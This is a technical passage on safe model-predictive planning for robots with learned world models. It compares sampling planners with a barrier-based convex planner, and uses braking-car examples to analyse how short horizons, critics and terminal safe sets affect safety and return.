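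If every sample had the same independent chance of success on every map, 32 times as many samples would have raised the success rate much further, to about 80%. More likely, a few maps are easy, and on most of the others MPPI almost never samples the right region because its noise stays close to the starting sequence. Cao and colleagues trained a network that takes the map as input and proposes steering commands that spread trajectories over the free space. About 47% of these trajectories avoided collisions, and with 128 of them the planner reached the goal 44% of the time. Better proposals raised the success rate far more than extra computation did, though the vehicle's model was known and the network needed training examples from similar maps.

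### Successive convex programming with a barrier at every step

All these sampling planners draw sequences first, then use the constraint to score or filter them. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, November 2026) instead uses the constraint to direct the search. It adapts successive convex programming, an established technique in trajectory optimisation, to a latent world model. The technique replaces a difficult problem with a series of simpler ones that a standard solver can handle.

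Younger expresses safety with a *barrier*, which is a learned estimate of how far the robot is from danger. A network predicts the distance from a latent state z to the nearest hazard, and the planner subtracts a safety margin ε to get h(z). The plan must satisfy the following condition at every step:

$$h(z_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\, h(z_k), \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

The robot may therefore use up at most 5% of its remaining clearance per step. Suppose Point is 0.7 metres from a hazard and the margin is 0.2 metres, so h = 0.5. After the next step h must be at least 0.475, so Point can approach by at most 2.5 centimetres. At h = 0.1 it can approach by only half a centimetre. If the robot is already inside the margin, h is negative and the condition requires it to start moving out. The barrier changes smoothly and its gradient points away from the hazard, so the planner can use it to steer away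 early, whereas a 0/1 cost stays at 0 until the robot reaches the hazard.

The planner then works as follows:

1. *Start.* Take a complete plan and roll it through the model to get the predicted states.
2. *Linearise.* Replace the model, the reward and the barrier condition with straight-line approximations around that plan.
3. *Solve.* Find the best plan for the approximate problem, with a penalty on moving far from the current plan, because the approximations are accurate only nearby.
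4. *Check.* Roll the new plan through the full learned model. Accept it if the actual improvement is at least a quarter of what the approximation predicted. Otherwise keep the old plan and double the penalty on moving away from it.
5. *Repeat* until the plan hardly changes, or for at most 40 rounds.

For example, if the approximation predicts an improvement of 2 and the full model gives 1.2, the ratio is 0.6 and the planner accepts the new plan. If the full model gives 0.3, the ratio is 0.15 and the planner tries again with a smaller change.

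An approximate problem may have no solution that meets every condition, so the solver can violate the barrier condition for a large penalty. The final plan may still violate it. Younger calls a plan *certified* if the search has converged and the plan meets the barrier condition at every step in the model. To a first approximation, no small change can improve a certified plan without breaking a constraint, but a very different plan might be better.

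Straight-line approximations fail if the network's output curves sharply. Younger bounds this curvature by limiting how much each layer can amplify a change in its input and by using smoothed activation functions. For a typical network in the paper, the error for a change of size Δ is at most 52Δ². The error is at most about 0.005 for a change of 0.01, but could be as large as about 0.5 for a change of 0.1, so the planner has to move in small steps.

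#### The comparison with sampling planners

Younger trained the models on fixed datasets of about 0.9 million transitions from the easier Point goal task and about 1.15 million from the harder one. An episode ended at its first violation, so the violation rate is the share of episodes with a violation. All the planners used the same learned model, barrier and learned estimate of reward beyond the horizon. The convex planner first ran a small MPPI search, with six rounds of 512 sequences, and then improved the result. MPPI alone and a constrained cross-entropy planner (CEM) had about as much computing time per step as the convex planner. At a horizon of ten steps, this allowed them 65,536 sequences per round, 128 times as many as in the convex planner's initial search.

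The table gives the convex planner's result minus each sampler's, with 95% intervals in brackets. Negative numbers in the violation column and positive numbers in the return column favour the convex planner.

| Horizon | Compared with | Violation rate, percentage points | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (main comparison) | MPPI | −3.8 (−9.0 to +1.5) | +0.07 (−0.13 to +0.25) |
| 10 (main comparison) | CEM | −3.3 (−8.4 to +1.7) | +0.18 (+0.06 to +0.31) |
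| 20 | MPPI | −3.3 (−15.4 to +6.9) | +0.65 (+0.02 to +1.29) |
| 20 | CEM | −3.3 (−15.4 to +6.9) | +0.93 (+0.15 to +1.71) |
| 30 | MPPI | +3.3 (−8.3 to +16.7) | +1.13 (+0.40 to +1.90) |
| 30 | CEM | +3.3 (−8.3 to +16.7) | +0.98 (+0.07 to +1.91) |

None of the overall differences in safety is significant. In the main comparison, the convex planner failed in 21% of episodes and each sampler in 25%, a difference that could easily be chance. That comparison covers only the two models with a medium limit on how much the networks amplify changes. Over all six models with a ten-step horizon, the differences shrink to −0.1 percentage points against MPPI and +0.7 against CEM. Younger also compared the planners separately at each safety margin, and only one of those 20 differences in violation rate was significant, which is the number expected from chance alone at the 95% level.

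The gains in return at longer horizons are significant, but they depend on the samplers' computation budget. At 20 steps, the convex planner's mean return was 2.34. CEM reached 2.58 with 512 sequences per round, but only about 1.4 with the matched budget of 95,040. This drop may be due to model exploitation, since a wider search has more chances to find sequences whose returns the model overestimates. But Younger found that all the planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, so the cause is unclear. At 30 steps, the convex planner also beat CEM with 512 sequences. Each horizon had its own learned model and only 30 episodes on a single task, so part of the effect may come from the models.

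The convex planner needs to start from a sampled plan. When it started from its own previous plan instead, it failed in 58% of episodes rather than 21%, and it was the least safe planner on all six models. The method makes small improvements to the plan it is given, so if that plan leads into a cluster of hazards, the best nearby plan may be unsafe too. Most of the safety seems to come from the sampling. On the easier task, MPPI with 512 sequences per round failed in 23% of episodes and CEM in 18%, against 20% for the convex planner. The convex planner's improvements mainly raised its return, which was 1.30, against 0.87 for MPPI and 0.98 for CEM.

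These improvements are slow to compute. The convex planner took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per step at a horizon of ten, and 2.2 to 3.6 seconds at the longer horizons. A sampler with 512 sequences per round took 0.03 seconds at a horizon of ten. Williams and colleagues' car needed a new action every 0.025 seconds.

#### What the barrier reveals about a plan

When a sampler finds no safe sequence, there may be none, or it may have drawn too few samples. The convex planner gives more information, because if its search converges on a plan that still breaks the barrier condition, there is probably no safe plan nearby. On the harder task, the share of steps with this result rose from 0% with no safety margin to 26% with a margin of half a metre. The failure rate fell from 37% to 13% as the margin grew to 0.1 and 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at half a metre. With ten hazards and ten vases in a space four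 metres square, such a wide margin often leaves the robot no safe path.

A certified plan is safe only according to the model. On the easier task with no margin, the planner certified 97% of its plans and still failed in 57% of episodes. A margin of half a metre cut failures to 7%, but the return fell to about a third of its best value. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) base the margin on the model's errors, measured on data held out from training. Their planner, which also optimises with gradients in a latent model, requires every state that errors of that size could produce to be safe. The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that errors during operation resemble those in the held-out data.

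Younger's barrier gave useful warnings when its margin was at least 0.1 metres. For most planners, a violation occurred within the next ten steps after about 1 in 2,000 steps where the plan met the barrier condition, and after about 1 in 30 where it failed. For the convex planner without a sampled start, the rates were 1 in 900 and 1 in 15. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came after a plan that had failed the condition. Some of the difference in rates is expected, since plans presumably fail the condition mostly when hazards are close. The samplers showed the same pattern, so the useful warnings came from the learned barrier rather than from convex programming.

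In most of the failures in these experiments, therefore, the planner had found no plan that met the condition and carried out the best one it had. Younger suggests treating the lack of such a plan as a warning and handing control to a fallback controller, which for a robot like Point could be as simple as braking.

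## How a short horizon makes a planner miss danger and reward

A planner that can't find a safe plan may have made its mistake several steps earlier. Every action up to that point could have looked safe, because the planner predicts only H steps ahead. It can therefore miss a danger until no action will avoid it, or miss a reward that takes more than H steps to reach.

A planner that misses danger takes too much risk and violates its cost limit, while one that misses reward may stay within the limit for a whole episode without completing its task. Avoiding danger often requires a shorter horizon than reaching reward, because a robot can often stop within a few seconds but may need hundreds of steps to finish its task.

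Engineers keep horizons short because the controller has to act in real time. According to *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* (2025), latency makes the horizon much shorter than the task, and this short-sightedness often leads to a constraint violation eventually. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) likewise describes how a trajectory can satisfy every constraint within the horizon and still lead to a violation after it.

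### A car that brakes too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. Every 0.1 seconds, its planner chooses between keeping the current speed and braking fully. The planner has a perfect model, checks every possible sequence of these choices, and rejects any in which the car reaches the obstacle within the horizon. Among the rest, it ranks highest those that go fast now and brake later.

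With a horizon of 10 steps, the planner predicts one second ahead. At 10.5 metres from the obstacle, the car can still stop with half a metre to spare, but only if it brakes immediately. The planner predicts no collision and does not brake, because the car covers only 10 metres in one second at full speed. One step later, the car is 9.5 metres from the obstacle, which is less than its stopping distance.

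A crash is now certain, but the planner doesn't predict one. One second of full braking would take the car 7.5 metres, leaving it 2 metres short of the obstacle and still moving at 5 metres per second. The planner's rule doesn't penalize that remaining speed.

| Distance to the obstacle | Can the car still stop? | 10-step planner | 20-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 m | yes | drives on | drives on |
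| 10.5 m | yes, if it brakes now | drives on | brakes and stops in time |
| 9.5 m | no | drives on | |
| 8.5 m | no | drives on | |
| 7.5 m | no | finds no safe sequence | |

The 10-step planner makes the crash worse by delaying braking. At 9.5 metres from the obstacle, another step at full speed followed by nine steps of braking covers just under 8 metres, so the planner accepts that plan. It accepts the same plan at 8.5 metres. At 7.5 metres, every sequence reaches the obstacle within the horizon. If the car then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at 5 metres per second, whereas braking fully from 9.5 metres would have cut the impact speed to about 2.2 metres per second.

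A 20-step planner makes the right choice at 10.5 metres. It predicts that one more step at full speed followed by 19 steps of braking would cover almost 11 metres, so it rejects every sequence that starts by driving on. Replanning every tenth of a second doesn't save the 10-step planner, because by the time the collision comes within its horizon, no sequence of actions can prevent it.

### Irrecoverable states and the horizon they require

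*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* formally defines this situation. The designer lists the states that count as violations, such as contact with the obstacle. A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. The car at 9.5 metres and full speed is in such a state. The designer doesn't have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing the dynamics.

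The paper then assumes that violations follow fairly quickly. There is a number of steps H* such that, from any irrecoverable state s₀ and for any actions, the agent reaches a violation within H* steps:

$$s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{violation}} \quad \text{for some } t \in \{1, \dots, H^*\}$$

H* is therefore the longest time an agent can spend between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. For the car, H* is 20. If the car is just under 10 metres from the obstacle at full speed and brakes as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle after almost 2 seconds.

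A perfect planner that looks far enough beyond its next action never enters an irrecoverable state, provided that it starts outside one:

1. The present state is recoverable, so at least one sequence of actions never leads to a violation. The planner has at least one plan it can accept.
2. Suppose some action would lead to an irrecoverable state. Every continuation from there reaches a violation within H* more steps.
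3. Every plan that starts with this action therefore contains a violation within H* + 1 steps of the present. A planner with a horizon that long rejects them all.
4. The action it does choose leads to another recoverable state, and the argument applies again.

The extra step matters in rare cases. If the car is 10.99 metres from the obstacle, a 20-step planner predicts that the car can drive on for one step and then brake for 19, covering 10.975 metres in total, so it accepts the plan. After the first step, the car is 9.99 metres away but needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.3 metres per second. A 21-step planner would have predicted this collision and braked immediately, because it includes the last step of braking.

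"Perfect" here means that the model is exact and that the search finds a safe sequence whenever one exists. Real planners meet neither requirement. H* is also usually unknown, and it depends on the conditions as much as on the machine. The same car needs 40 steps to stop from 20 metres per second. From 10 metres per second on ice, where it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 100. A horizon of 20 steps chosen on a dry test track would therefore be too short on an icy road.

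For some dangers, H* is too long to be useful. A drone flying out over the sea enters an irrecoverable state when its battery can no longer take it back to land, perhaps 20 minutes before it falls into the water. At ten steps per second, that is 12,000 steps. The assumption also excludes states from which the agent can delay a violation by any finite number of steps but cannot avoid it, because no finite H* covers them.

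The definition so far applies only to deterministic systems. An appendix to the paper sketches an extension to systems with chance, in which an action is *p-irrecoverable* if the agent will eventually reach a violation with probability at least p, however well it acts afterwards. The corresponding assumption is that such an action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, where q is no larger than p. A planner that looks only H steps ahead can therefore underestimate the risk. If an action carries a 10% risk overall but only a 2% risk within H steps, a planner with a 5% limit would accept it. The paper leaves experiments on such systems to later work.

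A designer can also restrict where plans may end. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that an action with little immediate risk can lead to a state with no safe continuation, and recommends plans that keep a feasible stopping point and some reversible actions. With a 10-step horizon, the car's planner would brake in time if one added rule required the car to be able to stop after the last predicted step.

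### Reward that lies beyond the horizon

H* limits how far ahead a planner must look to avoid harm, but there is no similar limit for reward. Suppose a row of hazards lies between the Point robot and its goal. Point receives 1 unit of reward for each metre it gets closer to the goal, loses 1 for each metre it moves away, and earns a bonus of 1 when it arrives. The way round the hazards takes Point 0.3 metres further from the goal over the first 12 steps, then 1.5 metres closer over the next 30, ending at the goal.

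The whole detour has a return of 2.2, but a 10-step planner predicts only the first part, which has a negative return. Standing still has a return of 0 and a cost of 0, so Point stands still. Replanning at the next step gives the same predictions, so Point stands still again. It can repeat this mistake for the rest of the episode, staying in front of the hazards and incurring no cost.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* also criticises MPC for its computing time and for optimising reward only over the short horizon, though it accepts that MPC could provide safety when violations follow quickly. A planner whose horizon exceeds H* can therefore be safe but still perform poorly on long tasks.

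#### Replacing LAMBDA's policy with a planner

The experiment most relevant to the argument that planners are short-sighted comes from As and colleagues. They kept LAMBDA's world model but replaced its trained policy with a cross-entropy planner, then compared the two on tasks from SG6, a set of six Safety Gym tasks. The planner did worse, which they attribute to its lack of critics and its short-sightedness.

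In one example, the goal is outside the camera's view. LAMBDA turns until the goal appears and then drives towards it, but the planner fails.

Because both versions used the same world model, a better model cannot explain LAMBDA's success. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon, because replacing the policy also removed the critics and swapped a policy trained over many updates for a search that starts almost afresh at each step. Longer imagined trajectories are also unlikely to explain LAMBDA's success, because when Huang and colleagues ran LAMBDA for their own comparison, its imagined rollouts were 15 steps long, the same as their planner's horizon.

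When the camera doesn't show the goal, the model has little basis for predicting which way of driving earns reward, so most action sequences receive similar scores. Turning on the spot may bring the goal into view, but it earns no reward by itself. A longer horizon would help only if the model could predict the goal coming into view, then the drive towards it, then the reward. A critic reduces the need for such long predictions because it can learn from experience that states with a visible goal are followed by more reward. The planner can then give turning a higher score after predicting only a few steps.

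Huang and colleagues seem to have recognised that a limited view particularly handicaps planners. They gave the robots a rear camera view as well as a front one, partly so that planning-based methods would have more information.

The ablation therefore shows only that, on these tasks and with this world model, a planner without critics did worse than a policy trained with them. The failure that As and colleagues describe is a failure to reach the goal, so it is better evidence of missed reward than of missed danger. Isolating the effect of the horizon would require running the same planner at several horizons, with and without a critic, on tasks where the robot can see the goal from the start.

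### A planner with the true simulator

One of Huang and colleagues' baselines comes closer to isolating the effect of the horizon on safety. It plans with the simulator itself, so its predictions of the dynamics and costs are exact and it doesn't depend on camera images. It uses the constrained cross-entropy method with a 15-step horizon and no critic.

The planner still struggled to stay safe on the easier Point button task, where Point has to press a series of buttons while gremlins move around the floor. It didn't use a learned model, so model errors can't have caused this. Huang and colleagues blame the limited horizon and the lack of a cost critic. That is plausible because being able to stop doesn't guarantee safety around moving obstacles. Point can stop well before a fixed hazard and wait there safely, but a gremlin can run into it while it is standing still.

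A weak search could also be responsible. The simulator is slow, so Huang and colleagues limited this planner to 150 sequences in each of six rounds, compared with 500 in SafeDreamer's own planner. If safe sequences are rare among the gremlins, 150 samples may include none of them.

SafeDreamer's results give some reason to suspect the search. Its plain OSRP planner also has a 15-step horizon, and its safety check doesn't use a cost critic either. It takes the predicted cost over the horizon and scales it up to a full episode:

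$$\frac{\text{predicted cost over } H \text{ steps}}{H} \times L < b$$

L is the episode length and b is the cost limit, which Huang and colleagues set to 2 for camera tasks. With H = 15 and L = 1,000, a single predicted unsafe step scales up to an episode cost of about 67, which exceeds the limit, so the planner rejects the sequence. But it accepts a sequence with no predicted cost even if step 16 would be unsafe. Huang and colleagues nevertheless report that all the SafeDreamer variants converged towards nearly zero cost on their camera tasks, which include this button task. A 15-step horizon without a cost critic can't be the whole explanation if another planner with the same limitation did well.

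However, the two horizons may not cover the same amount of time. SafeDreamer repeats each action four times, so its 15 planned steps cover 60 steps in the simulator. If the simulator planner chose a new action at every step, its horizon was a quarter as long. Repeating actions lets a planner look further ahead with little extra computation, but makes it slower to react. Horizons given in steps are therefore hard to compare without knowing how long each step lasts.

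Huang and colleagues accept that OSRP may also fail to keep the cost at zero when the robot has to detect a hazard earlier than the planning horizon allows, as with the car and its 10-step planner. They therefore added a Lagrange multiplier to the planner. The resulting method, OSRP-Lag, also estimates later cost with a critic, and it behaved more cautiously on the harder Point goal task.

The planners also missed reward. On the easier Point push task, Point does best by wedging its head into a gap in the middle of the box and pushing the box quickly. BSRP-Lag's trained policy learned this trick, but both planners struggled to find it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the planned sequences were too short and too few for the search to find such a precise manoeuvre in the time available. Each planner had a reward critic, so a missing critic doesn't explain the result.

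### Why a longer horizon is not a free cure

If the car needs 20 steps to stop, planning more than 20 steps ahead can help, but the planner then relies on less accurate predictions, safe action sequences are harder to find, and planning takes longer to compute.

#### Errors grow with the horizon

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* notes that the predicted states a model takes as inputs may lie outside its training data, where it is even less accurate. According to the paper, imagined rollouts should ideally be longer than H*, but longer rollouts give errors more opportunity to build up. In tests of the paper's own learner, 10 steps worked slightly better than 5.

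A small model error can cancel the benefit of a long horizon. Suppose the model overestimates the car's braking by 10%, predicting a deceleration of 5.5 metres per second squared instead of 5. The predicted position is wrong by 0.25 metres after one second of braking and by about 0.9 metres after two.

At 10.5 metres, a 20-step planner with this model predicts that it can drive on for one step and then stop within another 9.1 metres. It drives on, and one step later a crash is certain. The 10-step planner with a perfect model makes the same mistake at the same place, but the 20-step planner begins to brake on the next step and hits the obstacle at about 2.2 metres per second instead of 5. A longer horizon with a slightly wrong model can still reduce harm, but it no longer guarantees that the car will stop.

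*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists properties that a learned model may leave out, such as friction, actuator limits, communication delays and worn hardware. These omissions bias every prediction in the same direction, so the errors don't average out over a long rollout.

#### Safe sequences become harder to find

The car has two choices per step, so there are 1,024 possible 10-step sequences and 1,048,576 possible 20-step sequences. At 10.5 metres from the obstacle, all of the 10-step sequences look safe, but only 49 of the 20-step sequences do, or about one in 21,000. A planner that drew 512 of the 20-step sequences at random would fail to find a safe one about 98% of the time.

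Starting from the previous plan would help the car here, because that plan would already include braking, but it would not help if a pedestrian suddenly stepped out 10.5 metres ahead.

#### What happened when the horizon tripled

Younger compared horizons of 10, 20 and 30 steps on the easier Point goal task and found that longer horizons made every planner safer. This is some of the most direct evidence that a short horizon makes a planner with a learned model less safe. It probably understates the effect, because all the planners had a learned estimate of later reward and the barrier made them slow down well before they reached a hazard. A planner with neither aid would presumably gain more from looking further ahead. But some of the improvement may come from differences between the world models, since Younger trained separate models for the longer horizons on longer stretches of data.

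Return did not keep rising with the horizon:

| Planner | Mean return at 20 steps | Mean return at 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Convex planner | 2.34 | 2.26 |
| MPPI, 512 sequences per round | 2.07 | 1.59 |
| CEM, 512 sequences per round | 2.58 | 1.22 |

The convex planner lost little of its return, while CEM lost more than half. The planners all used the same model at each horizon, so a worse model at 30 steps can't by itself explain why the sampling planners did so much worse. The convex planner's result shows that better plans were available. Drawing more samples did not help much, since CEM earned a return of only about 1.3 at 30 steps even with 120,000 sequences per round.

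The predictions may also have become worse at the longer horizon. The planners overestimated their discounted return by 2.05 to 2.19 on average at 10 steps, and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. Younger expected some overestimation at every horizon because of how the estimate of later reward was trained. The increase is only weak evidence that errors built up, because it is modest and the results at 10 steps come from a wider set of models.

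The horizon's effect on computing time is clearer. Dividing the samplers' planning time by the number of sequences per round gives about 11 microseconds per sequence at 10 steps, 22 at 20 and 32 at 30, so the time for a fixed number of samples grows in proportion to the horizon. The convex planner also converged less often as the horizon grew, on 53% of steps at a horizon of 20 and 32% at a horizon of 30, and each step took more than 2 seconds. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover over 20 metres, twice its stopping distance, before such a planner had chosen its next action.

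#### Harm that the prediction leaves out

A planner would miss some harm even with an unlimited horizon. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car that merges a little assertively. It avoids a collision, but the drivers behind it brake one after another, which creates danger further back. Repeated cautious waiting can avoid each immediate conflict but lead to deadlock or make others behave less predictably. The paper argues that longer predictions can't solve this problem, and that a system should also keep a record of its failures and near misses, including what it did and what followed.

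A longer horizon can reveal the danger a merging car creates for the traffic behind it only if the model predicts how other drivers respond and the cost function includes their collisions. If the model assumes the other cars will keep their speed, or the cost function counts only the planner's own collisions, the plan will look safe at any horizon.

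## Extending a planner's sight beyond its horizon

A planner that predicts only H steps ahead can still account for later events by evaluating the state in which each plan ends. It can add an estimate of the reward or cost that will follow from that state. It can also reject any plan that ends in a state from which no known controller could keep the robot safe.

### A reward critic at the end of each plan

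The Point robot that stood still in front of a row of hazards had to move 0.3 metres away from its goal over 12 steps before it could come 1.5 metres closer over the next 30. Suppose its 10-step planner now adds a reward critic's estimate for the last predicted state, with γ = 0.99. Ten steps into the detour, Point has lost 0.24 in discounted reward, but an accurate critic values its new position at 1.96, so the plan scores

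$$-0.24 + 0.99^{10} \times 1.96 \approx 1.53$$

If Point stands still for ten steps, it earns nothing and ends where it started. The critic assigns that position a value of 1.53, which discounting reduces to a score of 1.39. This is lower than the detour's score, so the planner takes the detour. The margin is small, and Point would stand still again if the critic undervalued the position partway along the detour by more than about 0.16.

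In general, the planner looks for the actions that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H)\big]$$

where V̂ is the critic and r_t is the predicted reward at step t. LOOP, the method of Sikchi and colleagues, plans this way. A standard model-free algorithm trains the critic on stored real experience, together with a policy. An earlier method, POLO, instead runs a search for each state on which it trains its critic, which is slow. When Sikchi and colleagues reimplemented POLO, it took about 84 hours to train for 100,000 steps on a simulated running robot, compared with about 7 for LOOP.

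#### Critic error against model error

Sikchi and colleagues prove a limit on how much return such a planner can lose compared with the best possible policy:

$$J^{*}-J \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[C(\epsilon_m,H,\gamma)+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\epsilon_v\Big]$$

$$C(\epsilon_m,H,\gamma) = \epsilon_m\Big[R_{\max}\big(\gamma + 2\gamma^2 + \dots + (H-1)\gamma^{H-1}\big) + H\gamma^H V_{\max}\Big]$$

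- ε_v is the critic's largest error in any state.
- ε_m is the model's largest error over one step, measured as the biggest gap between the probabilities that the model and the real world give to any event.
- ε_p is the return lost because the search misses the best plan.
- R_max is the largest reward per step, and V_max is the largest value the critic can give.

The critic's error is multiplied by γ^H because its estimate applies only after H steps. The model's error is multiplied by factors that rise from 1 to H because each predicted step can add another ε_m. The fraction in front accounts for these errors recurring with every new plan. The proof assumes that the agent carries out all H actions before it plans again, so it plans less often when H is larger.

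Here is the limit for γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1, critic values of at most 20, ε_v = 0.1, ε_m = 0.001 and a perfect search:

| Horizon | Loss from critic error | Loss from model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.80 | 3.96 | 23.76 |
| 8 | 2.39 | 4.51 | 6.90 |
| 15 | 1.23 | 5.05 | 6.28 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 6.16 | 6.73 |

Lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 30 cuts the critic's share of the error by a factor of about 35 and raises the model's share by a little over half. The best of these horizons is 15 steps, because beyond that the model's error grows more than the critic's error shrinks.

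The limit is too loose for choosing a horizon. In this example, the model's probability for any event is off by at most a tenth of a percentage point, yet the limit still allows a loss of 6 units from a return of about 20. The growth in the model's share also depends on V_max. If V_max were 100, the maximum return from rewards of 1 per step, the fraction in front would shrink exactly as fast as C grows, and the model's share would be the same at every horizon.

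A planner without a critic is equivalent to one whose critic outputs zero for every state, so its ε_v is the largest true value of any state. In the example, ε_v is then 20, which is too large for the theorem to give a useful limit at any of these horizons.

Experiments on an industrial robot arm in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) support the idea that planning can make up for a poor critic. The critic, a learned estimate of long-run performance, helped the planner avoid local minima, dead ends like Point's spot in front of the hazards. Optimising the trajectory compensated for the critic's inaccuracies. The planner also enforced obstacle avoidance as a hard constraint, so it remained safe in situations outside the critic's training data.

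#### The SafeLOOP experiments

SafeLOOP plans for zero cost within its horizon, evaluating each action sequence by the worst prediction in its ensemble. The horizon is eight actions, and each action in Safety Gym lasts five simulator steps, so SafeLOOP plans 40 steps ahead.

On the easier Point and Car goal tasks, SafeLOOP reached a higher reward than three model-free methods, including Constrained Policy Optimization and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and learned orders of magnitude faster. Its average cost fell below 10, well under the benchmark's usual limit of 25. To make the comparison fairer, Sikchi and colleagues set the other methods' cost limit to SafeLOOP's final cost. But these results don't isolate the effect of the critic, because the model alone could explain the faster learning.

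In one test, a simulated radio-controlled car earned reward for driving at a target speed round a circle with a radius of 1 metre, and had to stay within 1.2 metres of the centre. SafeLOOP learned to drift round the circle safely. safePETS, a similar planner without a critic, did not learn to drift and earned less reward, which Sikchi and colleagues attribute to its short horizon. The two were about equally safe, so the critic's clear benefit was higher reward.

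### A cost critic for later harm

A reward critic doesn't estimate harm after the last predicted step, and it can make that harm more likely. Suppose a hazard lies between Point and its goal, and one plan ends at the hazard's edge at full speed. The plan has no predicted cost, and the reward critic gives its last state a high value because Point is near the goal and moving towards it. A plan that brakes ends further away and scores less, so the planner chooses the dangerous one. SafeLOOP has this weakness because it doesn't estimate cost after the horizon. Its low costs suggest that 40 simulator steps were usually enough for Point and Car to avoid the hazards.

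The remedy is to add a cost critic's estimate to the predicted costs c_0, c_1 and so on before comparing the total with the limit:

$$c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} c_{H-1} + \gamma^H \hat V_C(s_H) \le d$$

If Point will spend 20 steps crossing the hazard, an accurate cost critic estimates a cost of about 18.2 at the hazard's edge. With a ten-step horizon, the plan's total cost is about 16.5. A planner with a cost limit of 5 rejects this plan and can choose the one that brakes.

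The estimate of costs beyond the horizon depends on what the robot does there. A critic trained on a reckless policy predicts high costs in states from which a planner could easily avoid harm, so the planner becomes too cautious. If the policy is skilful, the critic may predict low costs in states from which the planner's own search cannot find a safe course of action. Methods that train a policy under a cost limit alongside the planner, such as SafeDreamer and the method in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), at least have a suitable policy for the critic to evaluate.

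Errors in the cost critic can cause harm or inaction. If the critic estimates 3 at the hazard's edge instead of 18.2, the plan's total is 2.7 and the planner accepts it. Replanning may correct the mistake once the hazard is within the horizon, but by then it may be too late to stop. The search also tends to find such errors, because sequences with a high reward and an underestimated cost rank highest among the hundreds it compares. If the critic overestimates cost instead, the planner rejects safe detours and Point stands still again.

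Discounting does little to reduce the critic's error, 86% of which remains after 15 steps at γ = 0.99. A cost limit of zero is especially difficult because a network rarely outputs exactly zero, and an estimate of 0.01 in a safe state would be enough to reject the plan. The designer has to allow some tolerance, but a tolerance of 0.01 would also accept plans with a real 1% chance of an unsafe step.

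### Ending every plan in a safe set

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that a penalty on the last predicted state can discourage a bad ending but cannot rule it out. A constraint can rule it out by making the planner accept only plans that end inside a *terminal safe set*, which the designer specifies. Every state in the set must satisfy the safety constraints, and a known backup controller must be able to keep the robot in the set from then on.

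For the car that braked too late, the backup controller is full braking. The set contains every state in which the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. The car therefore needs 10 metres at 10 metres per second and 2.5 metres at half that speed. At 10.5 metres, where the original 10-step planner drove on, a planner with the new rule evaluates its plans as follows:

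| Plan | Distance left | Final speed | Distance needed | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for ten steps | 3.00 m | 5.0 m/s | 2.50 m | yes |
| Drive on for one step, brake for nine | 2.53 m | 5.5 m/s | 3.03 m | no |
| Drive on for ten steps | 0.50 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.00 m | no |

The planner rejects the second plan, which is the safest of those that start by driving on, so it rejects the others too and brakes in time. Even a one-step planner would do the same, because another step at full speed would leave the car 9.5 metres from the obstacle, and it needs 10 metres to stop.

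The size of the set affects performance. A set containing only stationary states would also be valid, because a stopped car can stay stopped. But a 10-step planner would then have to be able to stop the car within one second, which limits its speed to 5 metres per second. Derajić therefore prefers larger sets. The ideal set contains every state from which the robot can avoid a violation forever.

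#### Why one safe plan guarantees another

Once the planner has found one acceptable plan, another always exists at the next step. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* proves this as follows, here for a planner that carries out one action at a time:

1. The current plan has H actions. Every predicted state is safe, and the last is in the safe set.
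2. The robot carries out the first action. If the model is exact, it arrives in the state that the plan predicted.
3. The other H − 1 actions are still safe and still lead to the same last state.
4. From that state, the backup controller has a safe action that keeps the robot in the set. The planner adds this action to the end.
5. The result is a new H-step plan that meets every requirement, and the argument repeats.

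Control engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*. After the car brakes for one step, its new plan is the nine remaining braking actions and one more. The planner can search for a better plan, but if it finds none, it can use this one. With a terminal safe set, only the first search has to succeed, which matters for sampling planners because they can fail to draw a safe sequence even when one exists.

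#### What the guarantee needs

The argument assumes an exact model. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy, robust MPC, which allows for every error up to a known size. The planner tightens its constraints by the largest possible deviation from the predicted path. If the car's brakes might deliver anything from 4.5 to 5.5 metres per second squared, the safe set has to be computed for 4.5, at which the car needs 11.1 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. Brunke and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case usually leads to poor performance.

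The constraints must not change unexpectedly either. If a pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, step 3 fails because the remaining actions are no longer safe. Derajić notes that when a robot discovers obstacles as it moves, each new observation changes the safe set. Each set must then be valid on its own, and the old plan must also end inside the new set.

The guarantee also covers a constraint that must hold at every step, whereas a CMDP constrains an average and can allow a policy 25 unsafe steps per episode.

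#### A learned safe set on a robot arm

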